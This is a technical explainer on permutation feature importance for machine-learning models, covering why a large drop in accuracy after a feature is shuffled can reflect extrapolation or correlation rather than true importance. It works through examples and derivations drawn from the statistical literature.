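# Permutation importance as a one-way diagnostic: what a drop in accuracy after shuffling a feature does and does not show

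## The shuffling test and the case for reading it one way

Permutation importance measures how much a predictive model depends on one of its inputs. An analyst measures a trained model's accuracy on a table of cases with known outcomes, shuffles one column so that its values land in the wrong rows, and measures the accuracy again. The fall in accuracy is that column's permutation importance. The technique dates from 2001 and works on any kind of model without retraining, and many software packages include it. Analysts use the scores to decide which measurements to keep, or to get some idea of what an opaque model relies on. Statisticians disagree about how far to trust them. Mase, Owen and Seiler argued in 2022 that a small fall is good evidence that a column is unimportant, but that a large fall is often not good evidence that it is important.

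### Models, features and held-out data

The data form a table in which each row is a case, such as a patient. One column holds the outcome to be predicted, and the others hold features, the input variables the model may use, such as age or blood pressure. A learning algorithm uses the rows to produce a rule, written $f$, that turns a row of features into a prediction. The rule is then fixed, and statisticians call it a fitted model. Much of the trouble with permutation importance arises because the model gives a prediction for any row of feature values, even one unlike any case in the table.

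A flexible algorithm can partly memorise the rows used to train it, so accuracy on those rows overstates how good the model is. Analysts therefore test the model on held-out data, which are rows not used for training. *Permutation feature importance*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, says the shuffling test can run on either kind of data, but held-out data show which features help the model with new cases. A feature that scores high only on the training rows may be making the model overfit. The guide also recommends checking that the model predicts well before computing any scores, since a feature that matters little to a bad model could matter a great deal to a good one.

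### The original procedure

The shuffling test began in *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) as a tool for one kind of model, a classifier that takes the vote of many decision trees. Each tree sends a case through a series of splits ("is the patient over 50?") until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. To grow each tree, Breiman drew a training set of $N$ rows at random from the original $N$, putting each row back after drawing it. At every split, he let the tree choose only among a small random group of features.

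Some rows come up several times in such a draw and others never do. The chance that a given row never comes up is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, close to 0.37 for any sizeable $N$, so each tree leaves a little over a third of the rows unused. These rows, called the tree's out-of-bag data, work as held-out data for that tree, so the analyst does not have to give up any training rows. Breiman's importance measure uses them as follows.

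1. Grow a tree on its random draw, and set aside the rows that the draw missed.
2. In those out-of-bag rows, randomly permute the values of feature $m$. Leave the outcome and every other column alone.
3. Run the altered rows down the tree and save the class that the tree assigns to each.
4. Put the column back in order, do the same for the next feature, and so on through all the features and all the trees.
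5. For each row, gather the votes of the trees that had not trained on it, as cast with feature $m$ permuted. The most common class is the forest's answer.
6. Compare these answers with the true classes to get an error rate, and report the percentage by which it exceeds the ordinary out-of-bag error rate.

If a forest misclassifies 20% of rows with every column intact and 30% with feature $m$ permuted, the score for $m$ is a 50% rise in error. Breiman ran the procedure on medical and congressional voting data, using forests of 1,000 trees, and described the approach as "only a beginning".

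The calculation has changed since. In *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression*, the manual of an R package based on the original code, Breiman, Cutler and colleagues compute the rise in error for each tree, average it over the trees, and divide by the standard deviation of the differences. The two methods can give different results because under the 2001 rule a tree's changed vote matters only if enough other trees change with it to overturn the majority, whereas in the package each tree's errors enter the average directly. Anyone comparing raw scores from two programs should first check which quantity each computes.

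### The formula for any model

Nothing in the idea depends on trees. Let $x_i$ be the features of case $i$ and $y_i$ its outcome, and let $L$ be a loss function, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Squared error is the usual choice for numerical outcomes; for classes one can count 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Write $x_i^{\pi,j}$ for row $i$ after a random permutation $\pi$ of column $j$. The permutation importance of feature $j$, in the averaged form that Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, use, is

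$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

Both terms use the same $f$, and only the data differ. The result varies randomly from one shuffle to the next, so in practice the analyst repeats the shuffle and averages the results. scikit-learn computes $s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_{k,j}$, where $s$ is the model's score on the intact data and $s_{k,j}$ is its score after the $k$-th shuffle of column $j$. The choice of score can also change how the features rank, especially when one class is much rarer than the other.

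Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead of the difference in the formula above. They draw two cases independently, replace the first case's value for the feature of interest with the second's, and measure the model's expected loss against the first case's outcome. They define model reliance as this "switched" loss divided by the ordinary expected loss. A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that the loss doesn't change. The value can fall below 1 if the model treats a feature as a sign of higher outcomes when it is really a sign of lower ones, because replacing the feature with noise then reduces the loss.

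Within a single model, the ratio and the difference rank the features in the same order, because the ordinary loss is the same for every feature. The percentage that Breiman reported is 100 × (ratio − 1). Across models, the ratio and the difference can give different orders. The ratio is also undefined for a model that makes no errors, because its ordinary loss is zero.

In an example from scikit-learn, a linear model of diabetes progression reaches an $R^2$ of 0.356 on held-out patients ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average). Over 30 shuffles per feature, the average drop in $R^2$ is 0.204 for a measurement labelled s5, 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex. These four drops add up to 0.524, which is more than the model's total $R^2$, so permutation importances are not shares of a model's accuracy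 and their sum has no obvious meaning.

### Hypothetical inputs and extrapolation

Shuffling a column is meant to break its link to the outcome while leaving its values and their frequencies unchanged. But it also breaks the column's links to all the other features. Each altered row combines one case's value for the shuffled feature with another case's values for the other features, producing a hypothetical input that may not resemble any real case.

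Hypothetical inputs can be odd or even impossible. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children, and repeat an example from Mase, Owen and Seiler of people who finished high school before they were born. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, point out that if a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. For example, if a dataset of 1,000 people includes 500 men and 30 pregnant women, shuffling the pregnancy column puts about 15 of the 30 positive entries in men's rows.

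In the physical sciences, shuffling one feature can create mathematically impossible rows when another feature is calculated from it. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) concerns instruments that record the flashes of light gamma rays produce in the atmosphere. The features include the image's brightness, width and length, and a density, which is the logarithm of brightness divided by width times length. Shuffling only the width leaves nearly every row with a density that is inconsistent with its brightness, width and length. The paper calls the effect on the scores "non-negligible".

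The outcomes are also odd, because a hypothetical input keeps the outcome of the case that supplied its other features. The loss on a "pregnant man" is therefore the gap between the model's prediction for him and the outcome for an actual man who was not pregnant. An impossible row has no true outcome, so its loss is an "error" only in a loose sense.

Statisticians describe the general problem in terms of density. Each case is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and a low-density region is a part of that space where real cases are rare or absent. A model that predicts in such a region is extrapolating, because the training data did little or nothing to constrain its predictions there.

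Whenever features depend on each other, shuffling one moves rows into low-density regions, and it can move most of them there. Suppose two features each range evenly from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.1 in real cases. Plotted on a square, the real cases form a narrow band along the diagonal. After one column is shuffled, the two values in a row are independent, and the chance that they lie within 0.1 of each other is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The other 81% of rows fall outside the band. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) shows the same effect in a scatter plot of two highly correlated features, where many of the permuted points lie far outside the envelope of the training data.

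How a model predicts away from its training data depends on the kind of model. A linear model extends the slopes it learned, which is harmless if the true relation is linear. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, worked out what decision trees and neural networks do in the empty corners of the square. A decision tree cuts the space into boxes and predicts, in each box, the average outcome of the training cases inside it. A box that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some training cases. Its prediction is then an average over cases near one end of the band or the other, and those cases can be far from the hypothetical input's original row in both features. Neural networks' predictions vary more between training runs as the inputs move away from the data, so a prediction in the corner is partly due to chance.

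Hooker and colleagues distinguish two problems with shuffling. Even if an analyst knew the true relation between features and outcome exactly, shuffling would still treat two correlated features as though one could change without the other, which may or may not suit the analyst's purpose. When the model is estimated from data, the importance score can also be far from the one the true relation would give, because so much of it comes from regions where the model extrapolates. They consider this second problem at least as important, and their simulations focus on it.

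### The one-way claim

In a 2022 paper, Mase, Owen and Seiler argue for a measure of importance that uses only combinations of values that someone has actually observed. They criticize the popular methods on the grounds that nobody should trust an explanation built on impossible cases. In the discussion section, however, they allow that impossible data may be useful for testing whether a feature affects accuracy. Their example is Breiman's permutation importance, which they call a "one way diagnostic".

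They write that if accuracy hardly changes after the shuffle, it is reasonable to suppose that the feature has only a minimal role in the predictions. A large change, however, could occur because the fitted model extrapolates poorly into improbable or impossible regions. The test is therefore "persuasive when it indicates low importance but otherwise not". Another version of the paper more mildly calls the test "potentially unreliable" when it indicates high importance.

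Shuffling a column is a harsh test because it produces some bizarre rows, such as a retired child, alongside ordinary ones. If a model stays accurate on both, its accuracy does not depend on that column. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the predictions may have needed the information in the column, or the model may have behaved erratically on the bizarre rows. The test usually produces only a single number, which cannot distinguish between these explanations.

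Mase, Owen and Seiler argue that a large drop may have an explanation other than the feature's importance, which the test cannot rule out. They do not argue that large drops are usually misleading. The good direction concerns a feature's role "in predictions", meaning the predictions of the model under test, not whether the feature carries information about the outcome. They support the claim with a paragraph of reasoning rather than a theorem or an experiment, so both directions need checking.

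### Two identical features

A small example shows how far a drop in accuracy can depend on inputs that never occur. It has two yes/no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, coded 1 and 0. In every real case, both features equal the outcome $y$. Half the cases are (1, 1) with outcome 1, and half are (0, 0) with outcome 0.

Suppose one model outputs the value of $x_1$, a second outputs 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and a third outputs the value of $x_2$. On real cases all three are always right, so no amount of held-out data could distinguish them.

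Shuffling $x_2$ leaves each row's $x_1$ and outcome unchanged, so they are still equal, but the row's $x_2$ is now 1 or 0 with even chances. On average, a quarter of the rows fall into each of the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

- The $x_1$ model does not look at the shuffled column and stays at 100%.
- The "$x_1$ and $x_2$" model fails on rows with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, where it predicts 0 and the outcome is 1. It gets the other three quarters right, so it scores 75%.
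- The $x_2$ model is now guessing, and scores 50%.

Shuffling $x_1$ instead gives the mirror image.

| Model | Real cases | After shuffling $x_2$ | After shuffling $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| $x_2$ | 100% | 50% | 100% |

All the models agree on (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the differences in the table must come from (1, 0) and (0, 1), two inputs that never occur. A formula makes this exact. Write $[\,\cdot\,]$ for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. For any model that is perfect on the real cases,

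$$\text{drop for } x_2 = \tfrac14\,[f(1,0)=0] + \tfrac14\,[f(0,1)=1].$$

Only four yes/no rules are perfect on the real cases, because such rules can differ only in their answers at (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are the three above and "$x_1$ or $x_2$", which also loses 25 points. The corresponding formula for $x_1$ has the opposite conditions in the brackets, so the two drops always add up to 50 points. The data fix that total, but how it is split between the two features depends on the rule's answers to impossible inputs. Fisher and colleagues call the range of reliance across all well-performing models "model class reliance". Here it runs from 0 to 50 points of accuracy for each feature, the widest range possible.

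All of these scores are correct about the model. The $x_1$ model ignores $x_2$, so its drop of zero describes the rule accurately. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same two features and the same rule, $f = x_1$, to defend methods that break the link between features. They compare two ways of dividing credit for a prediction with Shapley values, a credit-sharing rule from game theory. If the calculation takes into account that $x_1$ and $x_2$ always match, $x_2$ gets a credit of plus or minus one quarter, even though the rule never uses it. If the calculation treats the two as separable, as shuffling does, $x_2$ gets zero, which is the right answer for anyone who wants to know what the function computes.

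An analyst who took the zero drop as evidence about the data and concluded that $x_2$ was uninformative would be wrong, because $x_2$ predicts the outcome perfectly by itself, as the $x_2$ model shows. The 50-point drop for the $x_2$ model could lead to the opposite error, concluding that $x_2$ is needed to predict the outcome. That model does depend on $x_2$, but $x_1$ predicts the outcome equally well.

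Even a better method could not recover the "true" importance of each feature from these data. To say what $x_2$ contributes apart from $x_1$, we would need to know the outcome of a case in which they differ, and the data contain none. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes more generally that when a feature is perfectly correlated with the others, it makes sense to call its importance not estimable.

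Breiman observed in 2001 that a random forest picks each of two identical features about equally often, so permuting either one raises the error by the same amount. He also noted that once one of them is in the model, adding the other brings no improvement. The two-feature example reproduces this. Suppose every tree in a forest has a single split, on $x_1$ in half the trees and on $x_2$ in the rest. Shuffling $x_2$ leaves half the trees perfect and reduces the other half to chance, so accuracy falls by an average of 25 percentage points per tree. Shuffling $x_1$ does the same. Both features get a substantial score, even though a forest trained on only one of them would be just as accurate.

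Exact duplicates are rare in real tables, but the example still holds if the two features occasionally differ. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ in 2% of real cases, split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model's behaviour on those two combinations can then affect its real accuracy by at most 2 points, which is too little to notice in ordinary testing. In the shuffled table, the same combinations make up half of all rows, 25 times their natural share, so the model's behaviour on them can affect its accuracy by up to 50 points.

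## Theory: what the drop in accuracy measures

In the yes/no example, rules that agreed on every real case got different scores, so a score depends on the rule as well as the data. Hooker and colleagues distinguish the true function from a model estimated from data, and each has its own score. What they call a "model audit" summarizes one particular model, so it needs only the fitted model's score, which an analyst can compute directly. Learning about the outcome requires the true function's score, which the analyst can only estimate using the fitted model's score.

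### An identity for squared error

With squared error as the loss, a few lines of algebra show what the score contains. Let $m$ be the best possible predictor, which gives each case the average outcome of all cases with the same features. Let $f$ be the fitted model's prediction for a new case, and $f'$ its prediction for that case after another case's value replaces feature $j$. The score is

$$S = E[(Y - f')^2] - E[(Y - f)^2].$$

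The outcome $Y$ equals $m$ plus noise that the features cannot predict. The replacement value comes from an unrelated case, so the noise is uncorrelated with $f'$ as well as with $f$. It adds the same amount to both errors and cancels:

$$S = E[(m - f')^2] - E[(m - f)^2].$$

Writing $m - f'$ as $(m - f) + (f - f')$ and expanding the square gives

$$S = E[(f - f')^2] + 2E[(m - f)(f - f')].$$

The movement term, $E[(f-f')^2]$, is the average squared distance by which shuffling moves the predictions. It is never negative, and an analyst could compute it without the outcomes. The other part, the correction term, depends on the model's mistakes. It is positive if shuffling tends to push predictions further in the direction they were already wrong, and negative if it tends to push them back towards the best prediction. The derivation assumes held-out rows, because the model has already fitted some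 of the noise in the training rows, so that noise does not cancel.

If a model is the best predictor, $m - f$ is zero and only the movement term remains. Borgonovo and colleagues prove this for a perfect predictor, and note that the movement term is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. The score of a perfect model therefore measures how far its output moves when shuffling replaces the feature's value with one from another case.

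Real models are imperfect, and the same algebra shows how far their scores can stray from the true function's score. Let $e = f - m$ be the model's error on a real row, and $e' = f' - m'$ its error on the shuffled row, where $m'$ is the best prediction there. Then

$$S_f - S_m = E[e'^2] - E[e^2] - 2E[(m - m')\,e'].$$

Ordinary testing on held-out data gives information about $E[e^2]$, the model's excess error, which is the part of its error that the best predictor would avoid. Everything else on the right-hand side depends on the model's errors on shuffled rows, which ordinary testing does not measure. The formula also needs a value for $m'$, which the analyst would have to invent for an impossible row.

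The formula becomes simpler for a feature that has no bearing on the outcome once the other features are known. The best prediction never changes with such a feature, so $m = m'$, the true function's score is zero, and

$$S_f = E[e'^2] - E[e^2].$$

A useless feature's score is therefore exactly the amount by which the model's excess error grows between the real rows and the shuffled ones.

In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) analyse how this gap closes as models improve. They find that the error in a permutation score shrinks in proportion to the model's error, provided that the density of real cases stays above some fixed positive level throughout the input space. They call this a strong assumption because it limits how closely features can depend on each other. In their argument, the squared errors on the real and shuffled rows cancel. This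 is reasonable when the model has seen plenty of cases everywhere, but the two errors can differ by a factor of twenty when features are closely correlated, as in an example below.

### Linear models

A linear model predicts $b_0 + \sum_j b_j X_j$. Shuffling feature $j$ changes the prediction by $b_j$ times the difference between two unrelated values of that feature, and the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. The movement term is therefore $2b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$. The correction term works out at $2b_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(m - f, X_j)$. Least squares chooses its coefficients so that the leftover errors are uncorrelated with every feature, which makes this covariance zero. What remains is

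$$S_j = 2b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j).$$

Hooker and colleagues state this result for the training rows, where it holds exactly on average over all possible shuffles. The result has no term for the correlations between the features. The true relationship does not have to be linear, because the argument uses only how least squares sets the coefficients.

For standardised features, their paper gives a score of $b_j^2$ in the introduction and $2b_j^2$ in the theorem. The factor of 2 appears because shuffling replaces the feature with a random value, which adds its own variance. In the introduction, they average the model's predictions over all possible replacements before computing the loss, which removes this added variance and halves the score.

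The theorem supports the familiar reading of a regression coefficient as the change in the prediction per unit of one feature, with the rest held fixed. But $b_j$ here is the estimated coefficient, so if the estimate is poor, the score accurately reflects that poor estimate.

### A useless feature with a large score

Suppose $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, and $X_2$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.95 with $X_1$. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor is $m = X_1$, but a learning algorithm that cannot easily separate the two features has produced $f = 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$.

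The model's mistake is $m - f = 0.5(X_1 - X_2)$. The difference $X_1 - X_2$ has variance $1 + 1 - 2(0.95) = 0.1$, so the excess error is $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$. If the noise has variance 1, the model's mean squared error is 1.025, and the lowest possible is 1. With normally distributed data, an analyst comparing $f$ with $X_1$ would need about 650 held-out cases for the average gap in squared error to reach twice its standard error.

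For either feature, the movement term is $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The correction term for $X_1$ is $2 \times 0.5 \times \mathrm{Cov}(0.5(X_1 - X_2), X_1) = 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$, and for $X_2$ the same calculation gives $-0.025$. The scores are therefore 0.525 for $X_1$ and 0.475 for $X_2$, compared with 2 and 0 under the true function.

Other weightings of the two features show how loosely the data tie the scores down.

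| Fitted model | Excess error | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (the true function) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $0.75X_1 + 0.25X_2$ | 0.006 | 1.144 | 0.119 |
| $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | 0.025 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| $X_2$ | 0.1 | 0 | 1.9 |

The formula for useless features explains the 0.475. On real rows $X_1$ and $X_2$ stay close together, so using one in place of the other adds little error. On shuffled rows they are independent, so the variance of their difference rises from 0.1 to 2 and the model's excess error rises from 0.025 to 0.5. The score of $X_2$ is the difference between these two errors. The two squared errors are far from cancelling because the data, which in principle cover the whole plane, are very sparse away from the diagonal.

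Shuffling both columns together instead, so that each row receives another case's matched pair, gives the two models nearly the same score, 1.95 for the even mixture and 2 for the true function. The scores are close because no row leaves the region where the models agree. The data provide much evidence about the pair's joint importance but very little about how to divide it between the two features. Hooker and colleagues similarly recommend testing correlated features jointly. They prefer to refit the model as well, and note that the joint score cannot be recovered from the separate ones.

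Common methods can produce the even mixture. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, tends to spread weight across correlated features, and a random forest does something similar when it excludes one of them from a given split. Ordinary least squares can also produce the mixture by chance. With 40 training rows and noise of variance 1, the coefficient on $X_2$ has a standard error of about 0.5, so the theorem's $2b_2^2$ averages about 0.5 for a feature whose true coefficient is zero. If the features were uncorrelated, the average would be 0.05. Hooker and colleagues argue that large bias requires both correlated features and a flexible learning method, but judging by this calculation, a small sample can take the place of flexibility.

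### The hypothesis that shuffling tests

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, reached a similar conclusion by treating the shuffling test as a statistical test. A permutation test starts from a null hypothesis under which rearranging the data changes nothing that matters. They asked which null hypothesis would make it harmless to shuffle one column against all the rest. Writing $Z$ for the other features, their answer is

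$$H_0:\; X_j \text{ is independent of } (Y, Z).$$

If $X_j$ is independent of the outcome and the other features taken together, shuffling it leaves the table's joint distribution unchanged. Any model, however bad, then has an expected drop in accuracy of zero on held-out rows. Otherwise, the expected drop can differ from zero, either because $X_j$ is related to the outcome or because it is related to the other features. Only the relation to the outcome matters to someone who wants to know what the feature contributes to prediction.

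Dependence among features can produce a drop in accuracy even when those features have nothing to do with the outcome. Take $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ again, but add two features, $X_2$ and $X_3$, that are correlated at 0.95 with each other and independent of both $X_1$ and $Y$. Suppose a model has wrongly learned $f = X_1 + 0.5(X_2 - X_3)$. On real rows, the $X_2$ and $X_3$ terms nearly cancel, and the excess error is 0.025. Shuffling $X_3$ breaks the correlation and raises the excess error to 0.5, so $X_3$ scores 0.475. If $X_2$ and $X_3$ were independent, the same model would have an excess error of 0.5 both before and after shuffling, and $X_3$ would score 0.

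Strobl and colleagues also say that their null hypothesis is equivalent to two statements, that $X_j$ is independent of $Y$ and that $X_j$ is independent of $Z$. This claim is slightly too strong, because both statements can be true when the null hypothesis is false. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses a standard counterexample for another purpose. Two fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them shows heads. Each coin is independent of the other and, taken alone, of the outcome, yet the two together determine the outcome. If a model has learned this rule, shuffling one coin lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%. The large drop is warranted, because the outcome does depend on that coin once the other is known.

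A large drop is weak evidence about the outcome because shuffling tests $H_0$, which is usually false before anyone fits a model. Nearly every feature in an observational table is related to some other feature. Strobl and colleagues use hospitals as an example. Complication rates after surgery go along with death rates, but earlier research found that the association disappears among patients who are equally ill, because hospitals that take serious cases have more of both. A model that already has severity of illness gains little or nothing from the complication rate. Strobl and colleagues therefore proposed shuffling a feature only among cases that are alike in the other features.

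This stems from a disagreement over what "irrelevant" means. Raskutti and colleagues set out several definitions, and in the example with $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ and a correlation of 0.95, $X_2$ is irrelevant under some of them but not others.

| Sense of "irrelevant" | Condition | Is $X_2$ irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The function's output never changes with the feature | Yes for the true function, no for the even mixture |
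| Marginal | The feature alone carries no information about the outcome | No |
| Conditional | It adds no information to the other features | Yes |
| Risk-based | The best predictor without it is just as accurate | Yes |
| Causal | Intervening on it would not change the outcome | The equation does not settle this |

Whether $X_2$ has a causal effect on $Y$ depends on how the data arose. Changing $X_2$ in the world would change $Y$ if $X_2$ influences $X_1$, but not if $X_2$ is just another measurement of what $X_1$ measures. Neville and Tan use nearly the same setup, without noise, in *A Forest Measure of Variable Importance Resistant to Correlations* to explain the difference between conditional and marginal importance. They place importance measures on a spectrum between the two, with Breiman's shuffling nearer the conditional end than the older practice of adding up the improvement at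 each split in a tree.

Raskutti and colleagues also prove when some of these senses agree. The functional and conditional senses agree if the outcome is a sufficiently smooth, noise-free function of the features and the other features never determine the value of the feature in question. The marginal and causal senses agree in a randomised experiment. The first result applies to the function that generates the outcome, so we can't use it to infer a feature's conditional importance in the data from its functional importance in a fitted model. The even mixture is an example where that inference fails.

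Permutation importance has been related to risk-based relevance, but the two match only loosely. Risk-based relevance compares the best predictor that uses the feature with the best one that does not. Permutation importance instead tests a single model on rows in which the feature has been shuffled. For $X_2$, the risk-based relevance is 0, while the permutation importance under the even mixture is 0.475.

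### How correlation changes the true function's score

The problems described so far arise when a fitted model differs from the true function. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, studied the true function's score. They assumed that this function is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions $m_j(X_j)$, one for each feature. Shuffling feature $j$ then changes only its own term, and the score is $2\,\mathrm{Var}[m_j(X_j)]$.

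If the features and the outcome are jointly Gaussian, the best predictor is linear and the score is $2\alpha_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient in it. The coefficients depend on how the features overlap. For two features with variance 1, correlation $c$ with each other, and the same covariance $\tau$ with the outcome, each coefficient is $\tau/(1 + c)$, so each feature scores

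$$2\left(\frac{\tau}{1 + c}\right)^2.$$

With $p$ such features, every pair correlated at $c$, the score of each is

$$2\left(\frac{\tau}{1 - c + pc}\right)^2.$$

The score falls as positively correlated features become more correlated, and falls faster when there are more of them. At $\tau = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, two features score 0.44 each and ten score 0.03 each. A weaker feature that is independent of the others can therefore outrank stronger ones that are correlated with each other. For example, two features that each correlate at 0.7 with a standardised outcome and at 0.9 with each other score 0.27 each, while an independent feature that correlates at 0.6 with the outcome scores 0.72.

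Negative correlation has the opposite effect. The values below come from the two-feature formula with $\tau = 0.3$ and an outcome variance of 1. The last column gives the increase in the best predictor's squared error when one of the features is unavailable.

| Correlation $c$ | Coefficient | Score of each feature | Cost of removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
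| 0 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| −0.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.81 |

At a correlation of −0.8 the score is 4.5 although the outcome's variance is only 1, so a model given the shuffled rows does far worse than one that ignores every feature and always predicts the average. The best predictor there is $1.5(X_1 + X_2)$. In the original rows the two features largely offset each other, so their sum stays small. After shuffling they no longer do, and the predictions vary widely. Gregorutti and colleagues offer a similar intuition, that the outcome cannot be explained without both features because they vary in opposite directions. The last column partly supports this, since losing either feature does reduce accuracy substantially, but the score overstates the loss more than fivefold.

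These formulas seem to contradict the complaint of Strobl's and Hooker's groups that shuffling favours correlated features, but the two sides hold different quantities fixed. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each feature's covariance with the outcome, so the coefficients have to shrink as the features come to share more information. The critics fix the coefficients and raise the correlation. This leaves the true function's score at $2\alpha_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, so any rise they see must come from the fitted model. Gregorutti and colleagues also ran forests of 1,000 trees on positively correlated data and found that the average scores followed their curves, so correlated features do not always get inflated scores in practice either.

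These results apply to numerical outcomes with squared error. In classification, shuffling a feature affects accuracy only when it changes the prediction from one class to the other, and Gregorutti and colleagues could not find a comparably simple formula for this case.

### The limit for random forests

An additive function has no interactions, where one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, allowed interactions and derived what a random forest's score converges to as the training data grow. ("MDA" stands for mean decrease accuracy, another name for permutation importance.) Under their conditions the forest learns the best predictor, so its score converges to the true function's score, $E[(m - m')^2]$. They then split this limit into parts.

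Fix the values of all the other features. The real value and the substitute for feature $j$ are now independent draws, the real one from the values that go with those other features and the substitute from the whole column. The average squared difference between two independent quantities is the variance of one, plus the variance of the other, plus the squared difference between their averages. With $X_{-j}$ for the other features, this gives

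$$E[(m - m')^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(m \mid X_{-j})] + E[\mathrm{Var}(m' \mid X_{-j})] + E\big[(E[m \mid X_{-j}] - E[m' \mid X_{-j}])^2\big].$$

The term $E[\mathrm{Var}(m \mid X_{-j})]$ is the explained variance that the best predictor would lose without the feature. Dividing it by the variance of the outcome gives the total Sobol index, a standard measure in the study of computer simulations. Bénard and colleagues regard it as the right target for finding a small set of predictive features. The term with $\mathrm{Var}(m' \mid X_{-j})$ measures how much the function varies when the feature varies over its whole range independently of the others. It can be high even for a feature that the others make almost redundant. The remaining term measures how far shuffling shifts the average prediction for given values of the other features. It is zero when the features are independent and grows with their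 dependence, and Bénard and colleagues say it seems to have no clear interpretation.

In the 0.95 example, the true function $m = X_1$ gives $X_1$ a score of 2, which is the sum of three parts. The removal cost is only $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, because $X_2$ can replace most of what $X_1$ provides. The free variation of $X_1$ contributes 1, and the shift in averages contributes $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. Less than 5% of the score is therefore accuracy that a refitted model would lose. Extrapolation by a badly trained model does not explain the rest, since the model here has no error.

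The limit also depends on the software. Bénard and colleagues found three versions of the calculation in popular packages. The scikit-learn version tests the whole forest on separate held-out rows, and a second version averages each tree's own rise in error. Both converge to the full sum. The third version pools the trees' predictions for each out-of-bag row before measuring the error. Each tree has its own shuffle, so pooling averages over many substitute values, and the term for free variation disappears from the limit. For $X_1$, this version converges to 1 instead of 2. With dependent features and interactions, the versions can rank features differently.

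In two special cases the sum simplifies. If the features are independent, the scikit-learn and per-tree versions converge to twice the accuracy lost by removing the feature, and the pooled version converges to that loss itself. A large score then means, as most users hope, that removing the feature would greatly reduce accuracy. If the features are dependent but the function is additive, the full sum is twice the variance of the feature's own part, in agreement with Gregorutti and colleagues. Bénard and colleagues consider that quantity "quite relevant" for finding and ranking all the influential features, since it is zero for features that the function does not use and is not reduced when a feature has a near-duplicate.

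These limits require that real cases cover the entire input space, with a density above some positive level everywhere. Given enough data, the forest then has enough training cases in every corner to predict accurately there. In the band example, where two features never differ by more than 0.1, the corners would stay empty however much data was collected. Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that without their condition the forest has to predict where it has no training samples, and that its scores may then fail to converge to the right values. They call this an additional source of confusion. With unlimited data and full coverage, the fitted model's score and the true function's score converge to the same value, but that value still differs from the removal cost.

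### Describing the model or describing the world

Defenders of unrestricted shuffling do not dispute this algebra, but they say the score is not an estimate of how much performance would drop without the feature. In their view, it describes what a particular function does when one of its inputs takes a value chosen without regard to the others. For that purpose, the even mixture's score of 0.475 for $X_2$ is correct, since the formula puts half its weight on $X_2$. A score of zero would misdescribe the model, even though it would be right about the outcome.

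Fisher and colleagues use terms that reflect this reading. Model reliance describes one fitted model, and algorithm reliance compares models trained with and without the feature. To learn about the outcome, one can instead use model class reliance, the range of model reliance across good models. Among the weighted averages of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with an excess error of at most 0.025, the score of $X_2$ runs from 0 to 0.475 and that of $X_1$ from 0.525 to 2. So all good models of this kind rely on $X_1$, but some do not use $X_2$, which the scores of the even mixture alone would not show.

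Janzing and colleagues use a causal argument to defend the same position for Shapley values. They argue that much of the confusion comes from mixing up two kinds of probability. Observing that a feature has a certain value tells us something about the other features, whereas setting it to that value by intervention does not. Asking what a program does with an input means asking what happens when that input is set, and a program's inputs can be set one at a time even if the quantities they record are correlated. They conclude that ignoring the correlations is the right way to drop a feature. SHAP, a popular software package, ignores them as an approximation to the conditional calculation that its theory recommends. In their view, the approximation is correct and the theory is mistaken, so attempts to "improve" the package by respecting the correlations make it worse.

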